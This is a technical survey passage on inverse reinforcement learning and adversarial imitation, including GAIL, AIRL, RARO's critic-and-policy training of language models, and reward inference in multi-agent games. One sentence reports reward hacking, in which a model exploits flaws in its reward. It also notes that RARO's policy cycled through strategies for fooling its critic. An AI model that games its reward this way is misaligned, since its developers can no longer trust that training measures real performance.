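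LPAL also needs an explicit model of the environment. MWAL needs only a planner and a way to evaluate policies, and Syed and Schapire sketch a version for unknown dynamics, in which the learner estimates transitions from the demonstrations and assumes that any action the expert rarely took leads to a dead state. *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) instead lets the learner explore, and updates the policy and the reward a little at a time. Its error bound consists of the policy player's regret, the reward player's regret and the sampling error in the demonstrations. Regret is the loss compared with the best fixed choice in hindsight. Later methods use neural networks for both players. *Unknown mixing times in apprenticeship and reinforcement learning* (2019) extends MWAL to tasks that use average reward per step instead of discounted reward.

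### How cautious the worst case is

Brown and colleagues object that worst-case methods, among which they include LPAL, can produce overly conservative policies because they plan for a fully adversarial reward. They designed BROIL to avoid this.

In Syed and Schapire's game, the apprentice is cautious relative to the expert. It may take any risk the expert took, but it may not do worse than the expert on any feature, however much it would gain on another. This is why MWAL kept driving at top speed after watching the fast expert, although it still hit another car every two seconds on average. Slowing down would have prevented collisions, but it would have scored worse than the expert under the admissible reward that counts only speed.

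*Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with two routes. The expert takes the top route, which earns 100 under one reward and 70 under another. The bottom route earns 90 under both. Syed and Schapire's apprentice takes the top route, because the bottom one could earn 10 less than the expert. But a learner that considered the two rewards equally likely would prefer the bottom route, which averages 90 against 85.

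Huang and colleagues use the demonstration only to narrow the set of possible rewards. Their agent maximises its worst-case return over all rewards under which the expert is within ε of optimal. With ε = 25, both rewards remain possible, so the agent takes the bottom route, which guarantees a return of 90 instead of 70. The method also works in a new environment with the same features, because it does not need to know how the expert would perform there. But if the first reward is the true one, the agent earns 10 less than the expert, a loss that Syed and Schapire's game rules out.

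### What the opponent's weights reveal

MWAL's final weights do not estimate the expert's reward. In the two-state run, they ended at 0.493 and 0.507, which implies d = 0.014. The sign of d is right, but its size depends on the number of rounds and on how the planner broke the first tie. If the planner had returned the expert's policy in every round, both weights would have stayed at 0.5.

Syed's proof does imply a guarantee for the average of the weights over all rounds. Under those average weights, the expert falls short of optimal by at most v* plus an error that shrinks with more rounds. But when v* is zero, a constant reward also meets this bound, if the features can express one. Abbeel and Ng likewise give no guarantee for their algorithm's weights, though they found that the weights generally made intuitive sense. For example, the weight on collisions was negative for a driver who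 avoided them.

When v* is positive, no admissible weights make the expert optimal. The bad driver in Syed and Schapire's experiment hit cars on purpose, but the game only allowed rewards that penalise collisions or ignore them. So MWAL could not have recovered that driver's goal from any number of demonstrations, although it produced a policy that avoided all collisions.

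## Adversarial training with neural networks

MWAL's opponent can put weight only on features that the analyst has listed. If the list omits something the expert cares about, a policy can do as well as the expert on every listed feature and still behave quite differently. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, replaced the list with a neural network that learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's. They derived their method, GAIL, from maximum-entropy IRL, although it returns a policy but no reward function.

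### From a penalty on rewards to a classifier

Let x_π(s,a) be the discounted number of times policy π takes action a in state s, as in the linear program LPAL, and let x_E be the same count for the expert. Ho and Ermon let the reward r(s,a) be any function at all and use a convex penalty ψ(r) to limit overfitting. Maximum-entropy IRL then chooses the reward that solves

max_r min_π { Σ r(s,a)[x_E(s,a) − x_π(s,a)] − H(π) − ψ(r) }, summing over s and a,

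where H(π) is the discounted entropy of the policy. Reinforcement learning on that reward returns the policy that solves the inner minimisation.

The expression is concave in r and convex in the visit counts, so the two players can move in either order, as in Syed and Schapire's game. The same policy therefore solves the problem in which r responds to π. For a fixed π, the opponent's best result depends only on the difference between the two sets of visits:

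ψ*(x_E − x_π) = max_r { Σ r(s,a)[x_E(s,a) − x_π(s,a)] − ψ(r) }.

IRL followed by reinforcement learning returns the policy that minimises ψ*(x_E − x_π) − H(π). This policy matches the expert's visits, and the choice of ψ determines the measure of mismatch.

Without the penalty ψ, the opponent can exploit any difference without limit, so the learner has to match the expert's visits exactly. This is impractical with a finite recording, because the learner could never take an action missing from it. If ψ allows only linear rewards, the result is either Abbeel and Ng's method or MWAL's game, depending on the limits on the weights, with an entropy bonus added in both cases.

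GAIL allows any positive reward and uses the penalty

ψ(r) = Σ x_E(s,a) [r(s,a) − log(1 − exp(−r(s,a)))].

The first term in the brackets cancels the expert's total reward. Writing D = 1 − exp(−r), which lies between 0 and 1, turns the opponent's problem into

max_D { Σ x_E(s,a) log D(s,a) + Σ x_π(s,a) log(1 − D(s,a)) }.

This is the usual objective for training a classifier, with D as the estimated probability that a state–action pair came from the expert. The best classifier is D = x_E/(x_E + x_π). With this classifier, the objective measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between x_E and x_π, up to a constant. The divergence is zero only when x_E and x_π are identical.

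The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Take a gradient step that improves the classifier's ability to separate these trajectories from the expert's.
3. Improve the policy slightly, using −log(1 − D) as the reward.

A generative adversarial network works the same way, but with a generator, such as one that produces artificial images, in place of the policy. For step 3, Ho and Ermon use trust region policy optimisation, which limits how much the policy can change in each update.

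In the two-state world, a learner that acts at random takes each action in A 0.75 times on average and each action in B 0.25 times. The expert moves out of A once and stays in B once. The best classifier gives D = 0.57 for moving out of A, 0.80 for staying in B and 0 for the other two actions, so the rewards are 0.85, 1.61 and 0 respectively. The learner's next update therefore makes the expert's action more likely in both states.

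Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, scoring it on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the expert. On the harder tasks it nearly always scored at least 0.7, however few demonstrations it was given. It matched the expert on a three-dimensional humanoid, where direct imitation never passed 0.6. Neural-network versions of Abbeel and Ng's method and MWAL did worse than the random policy on a four-legged robot. Direct imitation needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, moving an arm to a target.

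GAIL gives up MWAL's ability to outperform a poor expert. Its opponent can penalise any departure from the expert's behaviour, including an improvement.

### Keeping a reward that transfers

Once the learner matches the expert, D is 0.5 for every state–action pair they visit, so the reward is log 2, or 0.69, for all of them. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that GAIL's classifier is unsuitable as a reward. Stopping training early does not help much, because the reward then reflects how the learner currently differs from the expert. In the two-state example, staying in B earned more than moving out of A because a random learner is seldom in B. An entropy bonus leaves some information about the reward in the final classifier, because it keeps the learner from matching the expert exactly. However, Ho and Ermon used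 the bonus in only one of their nine tasks.

Fu and colleagues' method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), gives the classifier a fixed form:

D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / [exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s)].

The learner's policy π is known, so the network only has to learn f. The policy is trained to maximize log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s,a) − log π(a|s). The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, so the learner is solving a maximum-entropy problem with f as the reward. At equilibrium D is still 0.5, but this now implies f = log π_E.

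The regression-based method takes the reward log π_E from an ordinary classifier. This reward explains the expert's behaviour perfectly but does not transfer to new dynamics. Its exponential sums to one over the actions in each state, so the maximum-entropy values are zero everywhere under any dynamics, and the best policy is always the expert's original one. Suppose the expert in the two-state world moves from A to B three times in four. If we rewire state A so that "stay" leads to B and "move" leads back to A, the learner will still choose "move" three times in four.

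AIRL therefore splits f into two networks:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The terms in h are potential shaping, which leaves optimal policies unchanged, and g is the reward the learner keeps. Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the optimal value plus a constant, if the true reward depends only on the state, transitions are deterministic, and the environment is "decomposable".

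For the same expert, f differs by ln 3, or 1.10, between the two actions available in A. This difference must equal γ[h(B) − h(A)], so h(B) − h(A) = 2.20. Since f is the same for arriving in B from either state, g(B) − g(A) must also be 2.20, which is the value of d that reproduces the expert's behaviour when β = 1. With g as its reward, the learner chooses "stay" in the rewired state A three times in four, which is the correct frequency.

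The third condition requires a chain of links between every pair of states, where two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. The two-state world meets this condition because A leads to both states. A chessboard on which every move changes the colour of the square does not meet it. With γ = 0.5, adding 0.5 to the reward of every white square and subtracting 1 from that of every black square leaves behaviour on such a board unchanged, so demonstrations there cannot show how the rewards of white and black squares compare. An option to stay put in every state would remove the problem, provided every state is reachable from every other.

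In random MDPs with 16 states, AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward up to a constant, and the recovered reward led to optimal behaviour after the dynamics changed. When the reward could also depend on the action, the resulting policy was only slightly better than random in the new environment. In a maze where the experimenters moved the wall after training, only the version with the state-only reward reached the goal consistently.

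The hardest transfer test used a four-legged robot with two legs disabled and shrunk. A policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward scored 130, compared with 316 for one trained on the true reward. The policy GAIL had learned on the intact robot scored −59. Zeng and colleagues' later algorithm scored higher on a similar test.

AIRL and GAIL performed about equally well when the environment did not change. In this setting, restricting AIRL to a state-only reward can reduce its performance. On a simulated running robot, AIRL scored 1,840 with an unrestricted reward, slightly above the expert, and 892 with a state-only one. The true reward in that task probably depends on the robot's actions as well as its state.

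### How errors grow with the horizon

*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy et al., 2021) classifies imitation methods by what the opponent compares. The opponent can compare the rewards that the learner and the expert collect on their own trajectories, or the Q-values of their actions in the same states. Those states can come from the expert's recordings or from the learner's trajectories. The table shows how the learner's worst-case loss grows with the number of steps T, where ε is the average error per step in the game.

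| The opponent compares | The learner needs | Loss grows as | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | The environment | εT | GAIL, maximum-entropy IRL |
| Q-values in the expert's states | Recordings only | εT² | Direct imitation |
| Q-values in the learner's states | The environment and an expert who answers questions | εHT | DAgger, which asks the expert to label states that the learner reaches |

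Suppose a wrong first action sends the agent over a cliff, where it loses 1 unit of reward on each of 100 steps, and the learner takes that action 10% of the time. Its expected loss is 10. A comparison limited to the expert's states counts only the first step, so the average error is 0.1/100 = 0.001. A comparison of rewards also counts the time spent at the bottom, so the average error is about 0.1. An average error of 0.001 therefore allows a loss of 10 under the first comparison and about 0.1 under the second.

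H in the last row measures how much loss a single mistake causes, roughly as the number of steps the expert needs to recover from it. If recovery takes one step, the loss grows as slowly as it does when comparing rewards. If recovery is impossible, H is about T and the loss can again grow with T².

The bounds assume the same ε in all three games, but a small ε is harder to reach when the learner compares rewards. At the cliff, the learner has to make the wrong move 100 times less often to get the same ε. More generally, Swamy and colleagues prove that when mistakes are irreversible, a fixed error rate in each state can produce a loss proportional to T², whichever comparison the learner uses.

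Comparing rewards also makes the search harder. If each of |A| actions leads to a new branch of a tree, a learner that matches rewards over T steps may have to search |A|^T paths. A learner that matches Q-values in given states chooses among |A| actions T times. With two actions and 20 steps, the first learner may have to search about a million paths, while the second considers 40 options in total.

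### Players that do not settle

The two players can also cycle without converging. This happens, for example, when the expert chooses B three times in four and the learner always plays the best deterministic policy for the current reward. While d is positive, the learner always chooses B, more often than the expert does, so the opponent lowers d until it is negative. The learner then always chooses A, and the opponent raises d again. The mixture of policies over many rounds can match the expert, but none of the individual policies in it does.

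An entropy bonus makes the learner's probabilities change smoothly with d, so play can settle at d = 2.20. Swamy and colleagues prove that the learner reaches an approximate equilibrium in a polynomial number of rounds if it has such a bonus and its opponent changes the reward gradually. The theorem covers finite state spaces and a learner that fully solves each round's problem. GAIL instead alternates small gradient steps on two neural networks.

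AdRIL avoids training a classifier by computing the opponent's reward directly from stored trajectories. In the paper that introduced it, AdRIL did better than GAIL in all the simulated robot tasks and avoided the collapse in performance seen with SQIL, a related method that never updates its reward.

*Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (2024) removes the opponent. Successor features are feature expectations from a given state and action onwards. The method updates the policy to bring its successor features closer to the expert's, without optimising an explicit reward. This works in principle because, for linear rewards with weights of bounded length, the worst-case weights point in the direction of the difference between the two sets of feature expectations. The guarantee requires features rich enough to express the expert's reward, so the method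 learns them along with the policy.

### Reducing exploration

GAIL needs few demonstrations but a lot of interaction with the environment. Ho and Ermon found that it required about as much as training the expert from the true reward. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that, in the worst case, standard IRL needs on the order of |A|^T interactions to come within half the optimal value of the expert. The learner may have to search the whole environment for good states, even though the demonstrations already show where they are.

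Their remedy is to start the learner in states from the demonstrations. One version, MMDP (moment matching by dynamic programming), trains a separate policy for each time step, beginning with the last. At step t, it does the following:

1. Place the learner in a state that the expert reached at step t.
2. Try a random action, then follow the policies already trained for the later steps.
3. After many trials, choose the policy for step t whose total reward from there on is closest to the expert's under the worst-case reward.

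These trials show which mistakes matter later. Suppose the goal is to stay in the top two of three rows, the expert stays in the middle row, and the learner's second-step policy sometimes slips down a row. Direct imitation copies the expert by going straight on the first step, so a slip leaves the learner in the bottom row. With MMDP, the learner moves up first, which is safer because a slip then leaves it in the middle row.

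MMDP needs a number of interactions proportional to T³|A|²/ε² at each of the T steps, apart from a logarithmic factor, but its loss can grow as εT², as in direct imitation. With two actions and 50 steps, |A|^T is about 10¹⁵. Guaranteeing a loss below 25, half the largest possible return, requires ε = 0.01 and about 2.5 × 10¹¹ interactions, ignoring constants. This is still impractical, so the theorem is more useful for understanding growth than for estimating actual running times.

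Starting from expert states can also hide the learner's own errors, because it gets less practice in the states it will reach by itself. Swamy and colleagues' practical algorithm, FILTER, therefore starts some episodes from expert states and others from the usual starting states. It was more efficient than standard IRL on simulated control tasks, but it requires a simulator that can start from a chosen state.

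In *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024) keep the ordinary starting states and train the policy on a mixture of its own experience and the expert's data. They show that the inner step only has to find a policy that competes with the expert, which is easier than finding the best policy for each reward. Their algorithms, with and without a learned model of the environment, needed significantly fewer interactions than standard IRL on continuous control tasks.

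### Language models

Language models usually learn from demonstrations by imitating the text directly. Many demonstrations contain an expert's answer but not the reasoning behind it. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, use an adversarial game to train models to reason, with only questions and expert answers as data. They learn a reward for answers, because directly maximising the likelihood of the expert's answer would mean summing over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it. To learn this reward, they use a version of the maximum-entropy gradient that raises the reward of expert answers and lowers that of the model's own.

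The reward comes from a critic, a language model that reasons before giving a verdict. In the basic version, the critic sees one answer and classifies it as the expert's or the policy's. As the policy approaches the expert, the critic's verdicts become uninformative guesses, as happens with GAIL's classifier.

In Cai and colleagues' method, RARO (relativistic adversarial reasoning optimisation), the critic compares an expert answer and a policy answer to the same question. The critic receives a reward of 1 for identifying the expert's answer, and the policy receives 1 when the critic picks the policy's answer. The critic can also declare a tie, which gives each player a fixed reward. The best values tested on a mathematics dataset were 0.55 for the critic and 0.60 for the policy. With these values, the critic should declare a tie whenever its chance of being right is below 55%. A tie gives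 the two players a total reward of 1.15, whereas any other verdict gives them 1, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

One model serves as both the policy and the critic. Half of the critic's comparisons come from a store of earlier answers. Without this store, the policy cycled through a fixed set of strategies for fooling the critic.

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The tasks were Countdown, in which the model must combine four integers to make 24; DeepMath, which covers general mathematics; and poetry writing. The poetry score is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the human poet's.

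| | Countdown, 1.5 billion | DeepMath, 7 billion | Poetry, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.0 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| Direct imitation | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| Best alternative without a verifier | 40.7 | 49.3 | 5.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with a verifier | 57.7 | 66.2 | – |

RARO trains without a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is correct. In the two mathematical tasks, however, the expert's answer is correct, so comparing the policy's answer with the expert's may come close to verifying it. Poetry is a better test of learning without a verifier. RARO's gain in poetry is large, but its poems still lost three in four comparisons, and the only judge was another language model.

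The critic is also useful after training. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote 16 answers to each DeepMath question and the critic chose among them in a knockout tournament, accuracy rose to 53.6%, from 41.3% with a single answer. Removing the store of earlier answers from training lowered single-answer accuracy to 35.4%, about the same as direct imitation. Removing the tie option lowered it to 38.6%, but this drop is less conclusive because the standard errors are about 1.9 points.

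On Countdown, RARO needed more training steps than reinforcement learning with a verifier, because the critic has to learn too. Training was stable on the mathematical tasks, but the rewards oscillated on poetry. Cai and colleagues also had difficulty extracting a clear standard from the critic, which may prefer very different answers at different stages of training. RARO therefore improves the policy without producing a stable reward that a person could inspect.

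*Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines a verifier, which rewards correct answers, with a classifier, which rewards answers that resemble demonstrations. In three domains, this improved accuracy as much as a verifier alone. The answers were also more varied and closer to the demonstrators' style, and there was less reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward. Engineering work reduced the instability of adversarial training but did not eliminate it. The results also depended strongly on the features available to the classifier, so the analyst still has to decide which aspects of the demonstrations the model should match.

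## Demonstrators who are themselves players in a game

Demonstrators may be playing a game with each other, as drivers in traffic or firms setting prices do. Each one's behaviour then depends on what the others do as well as on its own reward. This differs from Syed and Schapire's game and from adversarial training, where the expert acts alone and the opponent is a mathematical device for choosing the reward. Researchers usually model interacting demonstrators with a Markov game, which extends the MDP to several agents with separate actions and rewards, and assume that the observed behaviour is some kind of equilibrium.

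### The inverse equilibrium problem

*Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2011) posed the inverse equilibrium problem for one-shot games. The learner is given a list of outcomes, each recording every player's action, along with the features of each outcome, such as a driver's travel time and fuel use. It has to estimate the weights that turn these features into payoffs and predict how the players will behave in the same game or a similar one.

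A player in a game cannot simply maximise its reward, because its best action depends on what the others do. Waugh and colleagues therefore measure rationality by regret, the average amount a player would gain by always replacing one particular action with another. If no player has positive regret, the behaviour is a correlated equilibrium, in which players can coordinate through a shared signal such as a traffic light.

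The learner does not know the weights, so it looks for a prediction that has no more regret than the observed behaviour under every possible set of weights. If a prediction failed this test, the players would prefer their observed behaviour under some payoffs. Waugh and colleagues prove that these infinitely many conditions are equivalent to a finite set of linear constraints. They choose the prediction with the highest entropy among those that satisfy the constraints, and the multipliers on the constraints provide an estimate of the weights.

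The test simulated a rush hour with seven drivers and four routes, which gives 16,384 possible outcomes. The method came close to its best accuracy with 16 observations, while an estimate based on counting outcomes needed about 10,000 to overtake it. The method also predicted behaviour better than a logistic model in four altered games, including one with a new road. The simulated drivers were near equilibrium and their payoffs were linear in the known features, so the test suited the method's assumptions. It measured the accuracy of the predictions, not of the recovered weights.

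### Why Nash equilibria reveal little

In a Nash equilibrium, the players choose independently and none of them can gain by changing strategy alone. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) uses a hunting game to show how little one equilibrium reveals about the players' rewards. Two hunters each choose stag or hare. Each receives 3 if both hunt stag, 1 if both hunt hare, and 0 if they choose differently. Hunting stag together and hunting hare together are both Nash equilibria.

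A learner that only sees the hunters choose stag can conclude that neither would gain by switching to hare alone. It learns nothing about the payoffs when the other hunter chooses hare. The feasible reward set therefore includes games where stag is the best choice whatever the other hunter does, and games with an equilibrium in which the hunters choose differently. Freihaut and Ramponi also give a general formula for the feasible set of a pure equilibrium, but as printed it restricts the payoffs that their example correctly leaves free.

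Mixed strategies also make it harder to infer a player's preferences. A player who mixes two actions in a Nash equilibrium must expect the same payoff from both, since otherwise the player would drop the worse one. How often the player chooses each action therefore does not measure how much they prefer one to the other. If every outcome of a game has the same payoff, any mixture is an equilibrium.

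A quantal response equilibrium (QRE) avoids this second problem. Each player is Boltzmann-rational given the others' strategies, so the log ratio of two actions' frequencies equals β times the difference in their expected payoffs. Equal payoffs would produce equal frequencies, so unequal frequencies rule out the constant game.

A zero-sum game has exactly one QRE for any given β. Freihaut and Ramponi claim the same for games in general, but their own hunting game is a counterexample. With β = 5, it has three QREs, and the hunters choose stag almost always in one, 17% of the time in another, and 0.8% of the time in the third. The equilibrium is unique only if the players are noisy enough.

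### Two equations for four payoffs

Even a unique equilibrium leaves most of the payoffs undetermined. Suppose a footballer takes a penalty, shooting left or right, while the goalkeeper dives left or right. The game is zero-sum, and Q(L,R) is the kicker's payoff for shooting left when the keeper dives right. If the kicker shoots left with probability p, the keeper dives left with probability q, and β = 1, the QRE conditions are

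q[Q(L,L) − Q(R,L)] + (1 − q)[Q(L,R) − Q(R,R)] = ln(p/(1 − p))

p[Q(L,R) − Q(L,L)] + (1 − p)[Q(R,R) − Q(R,L)] = ln(q/(1 − q)).

The first equation compares the kicker's two shots, and the second compares the keeper's two dives. Suppose the kicker shoots left three times in four and the keeper dives left half the time. The right-hand side is then ln 3 ≈ 1.10 in the first equation and 0 in the second. Two equations cannot determine four payoffs, and both of the following games satisfy the equations.

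| Kicker's payoff | Preference game, keeper dives left | Preference game, keeper dives right | Guessing game, keeper dives left | Guessing game, keeper dives right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoots left | 1.10 | 1.10 | 2.20 | 3.30 |
| Shoots right | 0 | 0 | 3.30 | 0 |

In the preference game, the kicker does better shooting left, whichever way the keeper dives. In the guessing game, the kicker does better when the keeper dives the wrong way. The two games produce identical behaviour, so the learner cannot tell them apart however many penalties it watches. But if the keeper started diving left every time, the kicker would shoot left 75% of the time in the preference game and 25% in the guessing game.

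The shortage of equations gets worse in larger games. If one player has m actions and the other has n, there are mn payoffs but only m + n − 2 equations. When both players have ten actions, for example, there are 18 equations for 100 payoffs.

### Adversarial training with several experts

*Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) ext

ends AIRL, Fu and colleagues' adversarial method, to Markov games. The extended method, MA-AIRL, uses a different equilibrium from the QRE. If the players repeatedly revised their actions in turn, each choosing by the Boltzmann formula in response to the others' current actions, the probabilities of the joint actions would eventually settle. Those settled probabilities are the equilibrium. In a game with many steps, Q-values replace the payoffs.

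These joint probabilities generally have no simple formula. Yu and colleagues therefore use a pseudolikelihood, which multiplies the probabilities of each player's action given the others' actions. They prove that, with enough demonstrations, maximising it gives the same answer as maximising the full likelihood, provided the demonstrators follow this equilibrium.

In practice, each player has its own policy and its own classifier, which has the same form as AIRL's, including the shaping term. Training alternates between classifiers and policies as in AIRL, except that all the policies run together and each learns from its own classifier's reward.

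Yu and colleagues compared MA-AIRL with MA-GAIL, a multi-agent version of GAIL, using 200 demonstrations of 50 steps each. When three agents had to reach three landmarks together, MA-AIRL scored −47.5, MA-GAIL −52.8 and the experts −43.2. In a task where a speaker guided a listener, both methods were within 0.1 of the experts. In a competitive task, the correlation between learned and true rewards averaged 0.69 for MA-AIRL and 0.45 for MA-GAIL. These correlations come from the original tasks, so they do not show whether the rewards would predict behaviour with new partners.

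In the penalty example, if the kicker and keeper choose independently, the kicker shoots left 75% of the time whichever way the keeper dives. A learner that assumes the kicker responds to the actual dive will conclude that the dive is irrelevant and infer the preference game, even if the players are in the guessing game.

### Restricting the payoffs

Assuming that a few known features determine the payoffs can make up for the missing equations. In *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) study zero-sum games at a QRE with known β. They prove that the behaviour determines d feature weights uniquely if and only if the m + n − 2 equations have rank d, meaning they contain d independent constraints on the weights. Their algorithm estimates the players' strategies from the record and solves for the weights by least squares. When the rank is too low, it returns a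 set of plausible weights instead.

In the penalty game, suppose the payoff is θ₁ for any shot to the left plus θ₂ whenever the keeper dives the wrong way. The equations become

θ₁ + (1 − 2q)θ₂ = ln(p/(1 − p))

(2p − 1)θ₂ = ln(q/(1 − q)).

With p = 0.75 and q = 0.5, the only solution is θ₁ = 1.10 and θ₂ = 0, which is the preference game. These features cannot express the guessing game, so if the players are playing that game, the learner gets a unique but wrong answer. If both players choose each side half the time, θ₂ drops out of both equations, and the learner cannot tell how much, if anything, depends on the keeper's guess.

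Freihaut and Ramponi consider another restriction for zero-sum games, in which the reward is a sum of two parts that each depend on only one player's action. They show that the reward is then identifiable up to a constant. In a one-shot game this assumption removes the strategic problem, because the kicker's best shot no longer depends on the keeper. In a Markov game, the players can still affect each other through the next state.

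They also bound the number of samples needed to recover the feasible set for general games, if the learner can sample any state and joint action. The bound grows with the number of joint actions, and so exponentially with the number of players. Ten players with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions. For a QRE, the bound also grows with the inverse fourth power of the smallest action probability, so halving that probability multiplies the bound by 16.

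### When β is unknown

Liao and colleagues' equations require β, which an observer rarely knows. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, estimate β together with the payoffs of a zero-sum game. As in the two-state world, doubling all the payoffs and halving β leaves the behaviour unchanged. Virk and colleagues remove this ambiguity by assuming that the learner knows the length of the weight vector.

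Under that assumption, they prove that the behaviour determines both β and the weights if and only if the equations have full rank and the players do not choose all actions equally often. If every action has at least some minimum probability, the errors in the weights and in the temperature, 1/β, shrink as 1/√N for N observations.

The method does not estimate the scale of the payoffs from behaviour. If the analyst assumes the wrong length, the estimate of β is also wrong, but Virk and colleagues show that the relative sizes of the weights are unaffected. In simulations, the error in those relative sizes stayed low when the assumed length ranged from a tenth to ten times the true one.

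### Changing the opponent

Observing the kicker against a second keeper would let the learner distinguish the two penalty games without any assumption about features. Suppose one keeper dives left 50% of the time and another 60%. Against the second, the kicker shoots left 75% of the time in the preference game and 66% in the guessing game. If the second keeper instead dives left 51% of the time, the figures are 75% and 74.2%. The learner could still distinguish the games, but it would need over 100 times as many observations for the same confidence.

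*What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* (Liu and Lin, 2026) develops both points for games with many steps. It studies one player's payoffs, assuming that the discount factor and the distribution of random influences on choices are known, and that the payoffs stay the same across all observed situations. It identifies two separate obstacles. Potential shaping can hide part of the payoff when there is only a single set of transition probabilities, as it can for a single agent. The learner also sees only averages over the opponents' actions when there are too few opponent policies.

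Changing the transition probabilities cannot remove the second obstacle. Let M be the number of states and K the number of features describing how payoffs depend on opponents' actions. There are MK directions in which averaging can hide a payoff difference, and each new opponent policy removes at most M − 1 of them. Only the overall constant should remain, so the learner needs at least

(MK − 1)/(M − 1)

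opponent policies, rounded up. With two states, one opponent and two opponent actions, this comes to three. If the payoffs are unrestricted, the learner also needs a second set of transition probabilities. With ten states and three opponents who each either enter a market or stay out, unrestricted payoffs require nine opponent policies. If the opponents' effects simply add up, five are enough.

Liu and Lin also prove that the information can be extremely weak even when these counts are met. If the opponents' policies become ten times more alike, estimating the effect of one opponent takes about 100 times as much data, and estimating an effect that depends jointly on two opponents takes about 10,000 times as much. Their example is American and Southwest Airlines. Southwest was active in 95.4% of the 2,204 route-quarters, so its behaviour varied little. The most precise estimate of how American's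 payoffs depended on Southwest had an interval 52.7 units wide on the logit scale, while the whole range of observed behaviour covered 8.9 units.

In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) vary the opponents by placing agents in different groups. Each agent values its own reward plus a multiple of the other agents' average reward. The multiple is positive for an altruist and negative for an agent that wants to harm the others. Observing each agent in two groups can determine its own reward up to a constant, if the groups change the environment's dynamics in sufficiently different ways. With three agents and a two-player game, observing the three possible pairs can be enough.

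*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, by Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026), models a population so large that each agent responds only to the overall distribution of states. The method holds that distribution at its observed value and finds the maximum-entropy policy that matches the experts' features. In simulations of malware spread and consumer choice, the resulting policies closely matched the experts'. But the demonstrations come from a single population distribution, so any prediction for a different one depends on the assumed form of the reward.

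### Choosing what the other player faces

A learner who takes part in the game can create the variation itself. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies repeated Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds. The leader knows its own reward but not the follower's. It needs to learn enough to choose a good policy, but it may not need to learn the follower's reward exactly.

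Suppose the keeper is the leader, cares only about saves, and saves every shot when it dives the right way. In the preference game, always diving left saves 75% of shots. In the guessing game, always diving left saves only 25%, and the best policy is to dive left about 63% of the time, which saves 53%. A keeper that has only ever dived left half the time cannot tell which game it is in. Any policy it chooses next will save at least 8 percentage points fewer shots than the best policy in one of the two games.

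Bergerault and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In some games, no learner can guarantee a loss below a certain positive amount with probability above one half, whatever fixed policy the leader uses to collect data and however much data it collects. Their algorithm therefore keeps changing the leader's policy, choosing policies that should reveal the most about the follower's reward.

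With d reward features and K rounds, the algorithm's loss is at most proportional to d/√K, apart from logarithmic factors. In the worst case, no algorithm can do better than a loss proportional to √(d/K). The two rates match in K but differ by a factor of √d, so there may be room for improvement when the reward has many features. Both results assume a Boltzmann-rational follower with a linear reward. In a simulation of rangers and poachers, actively choosing the patrols improved both the recovered reward and the rangers' later performance.

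### A demonstrator who wants to be understood

Unlike the kicker and the poacher, a person teaching a household robot has a reason to help the learner, because the robot will act on what it learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this case in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In a cooperative IRL game, a human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ that only the human observes, and the robot starts with a prior over θ. Apprenticeship learning is a special case in which the human demonstrates first and the robot then acts.

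The human's best demonstration in such a game can differ from the best choice when acting alone. Suppose a person makes one drink, and a robot then makes ten. The person is equally likely to prefer tea or coffee, and gets 2 from the preferred drink and 0 from the other. A hot chocolate is worth 3, but the robot cannot make it. Acting alone, the person would make hot chocolate. The robot would then not learn whether the person prefers tea or coffee and would have to guess, for an expected total of 3 + 10 × 1 = 13. If the person instead makes the one they prefer of tea and coffee, the robot can copy it, and the total is 2 + 10 × 2 = 22.

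A learner that assumes the demonstrator is infallible and acting alone could not explain this demonstration, because hot chocolate would have been better under either value of θ. A Boltzmann-rational model would still favour the right drink, but it would treat the choice as a mistake instead of a deliberate signal.

### The cost of finding the best pair of policies

Because the two players share a reward, one planner can choose policies for both in advance. At each step, the planner chooses the robot's action and a rule that assigns the human an action for every possible θ. It then observes the human's action and updates its belief about θ. This turns the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a single-agent problem in which part of the state is hidden.

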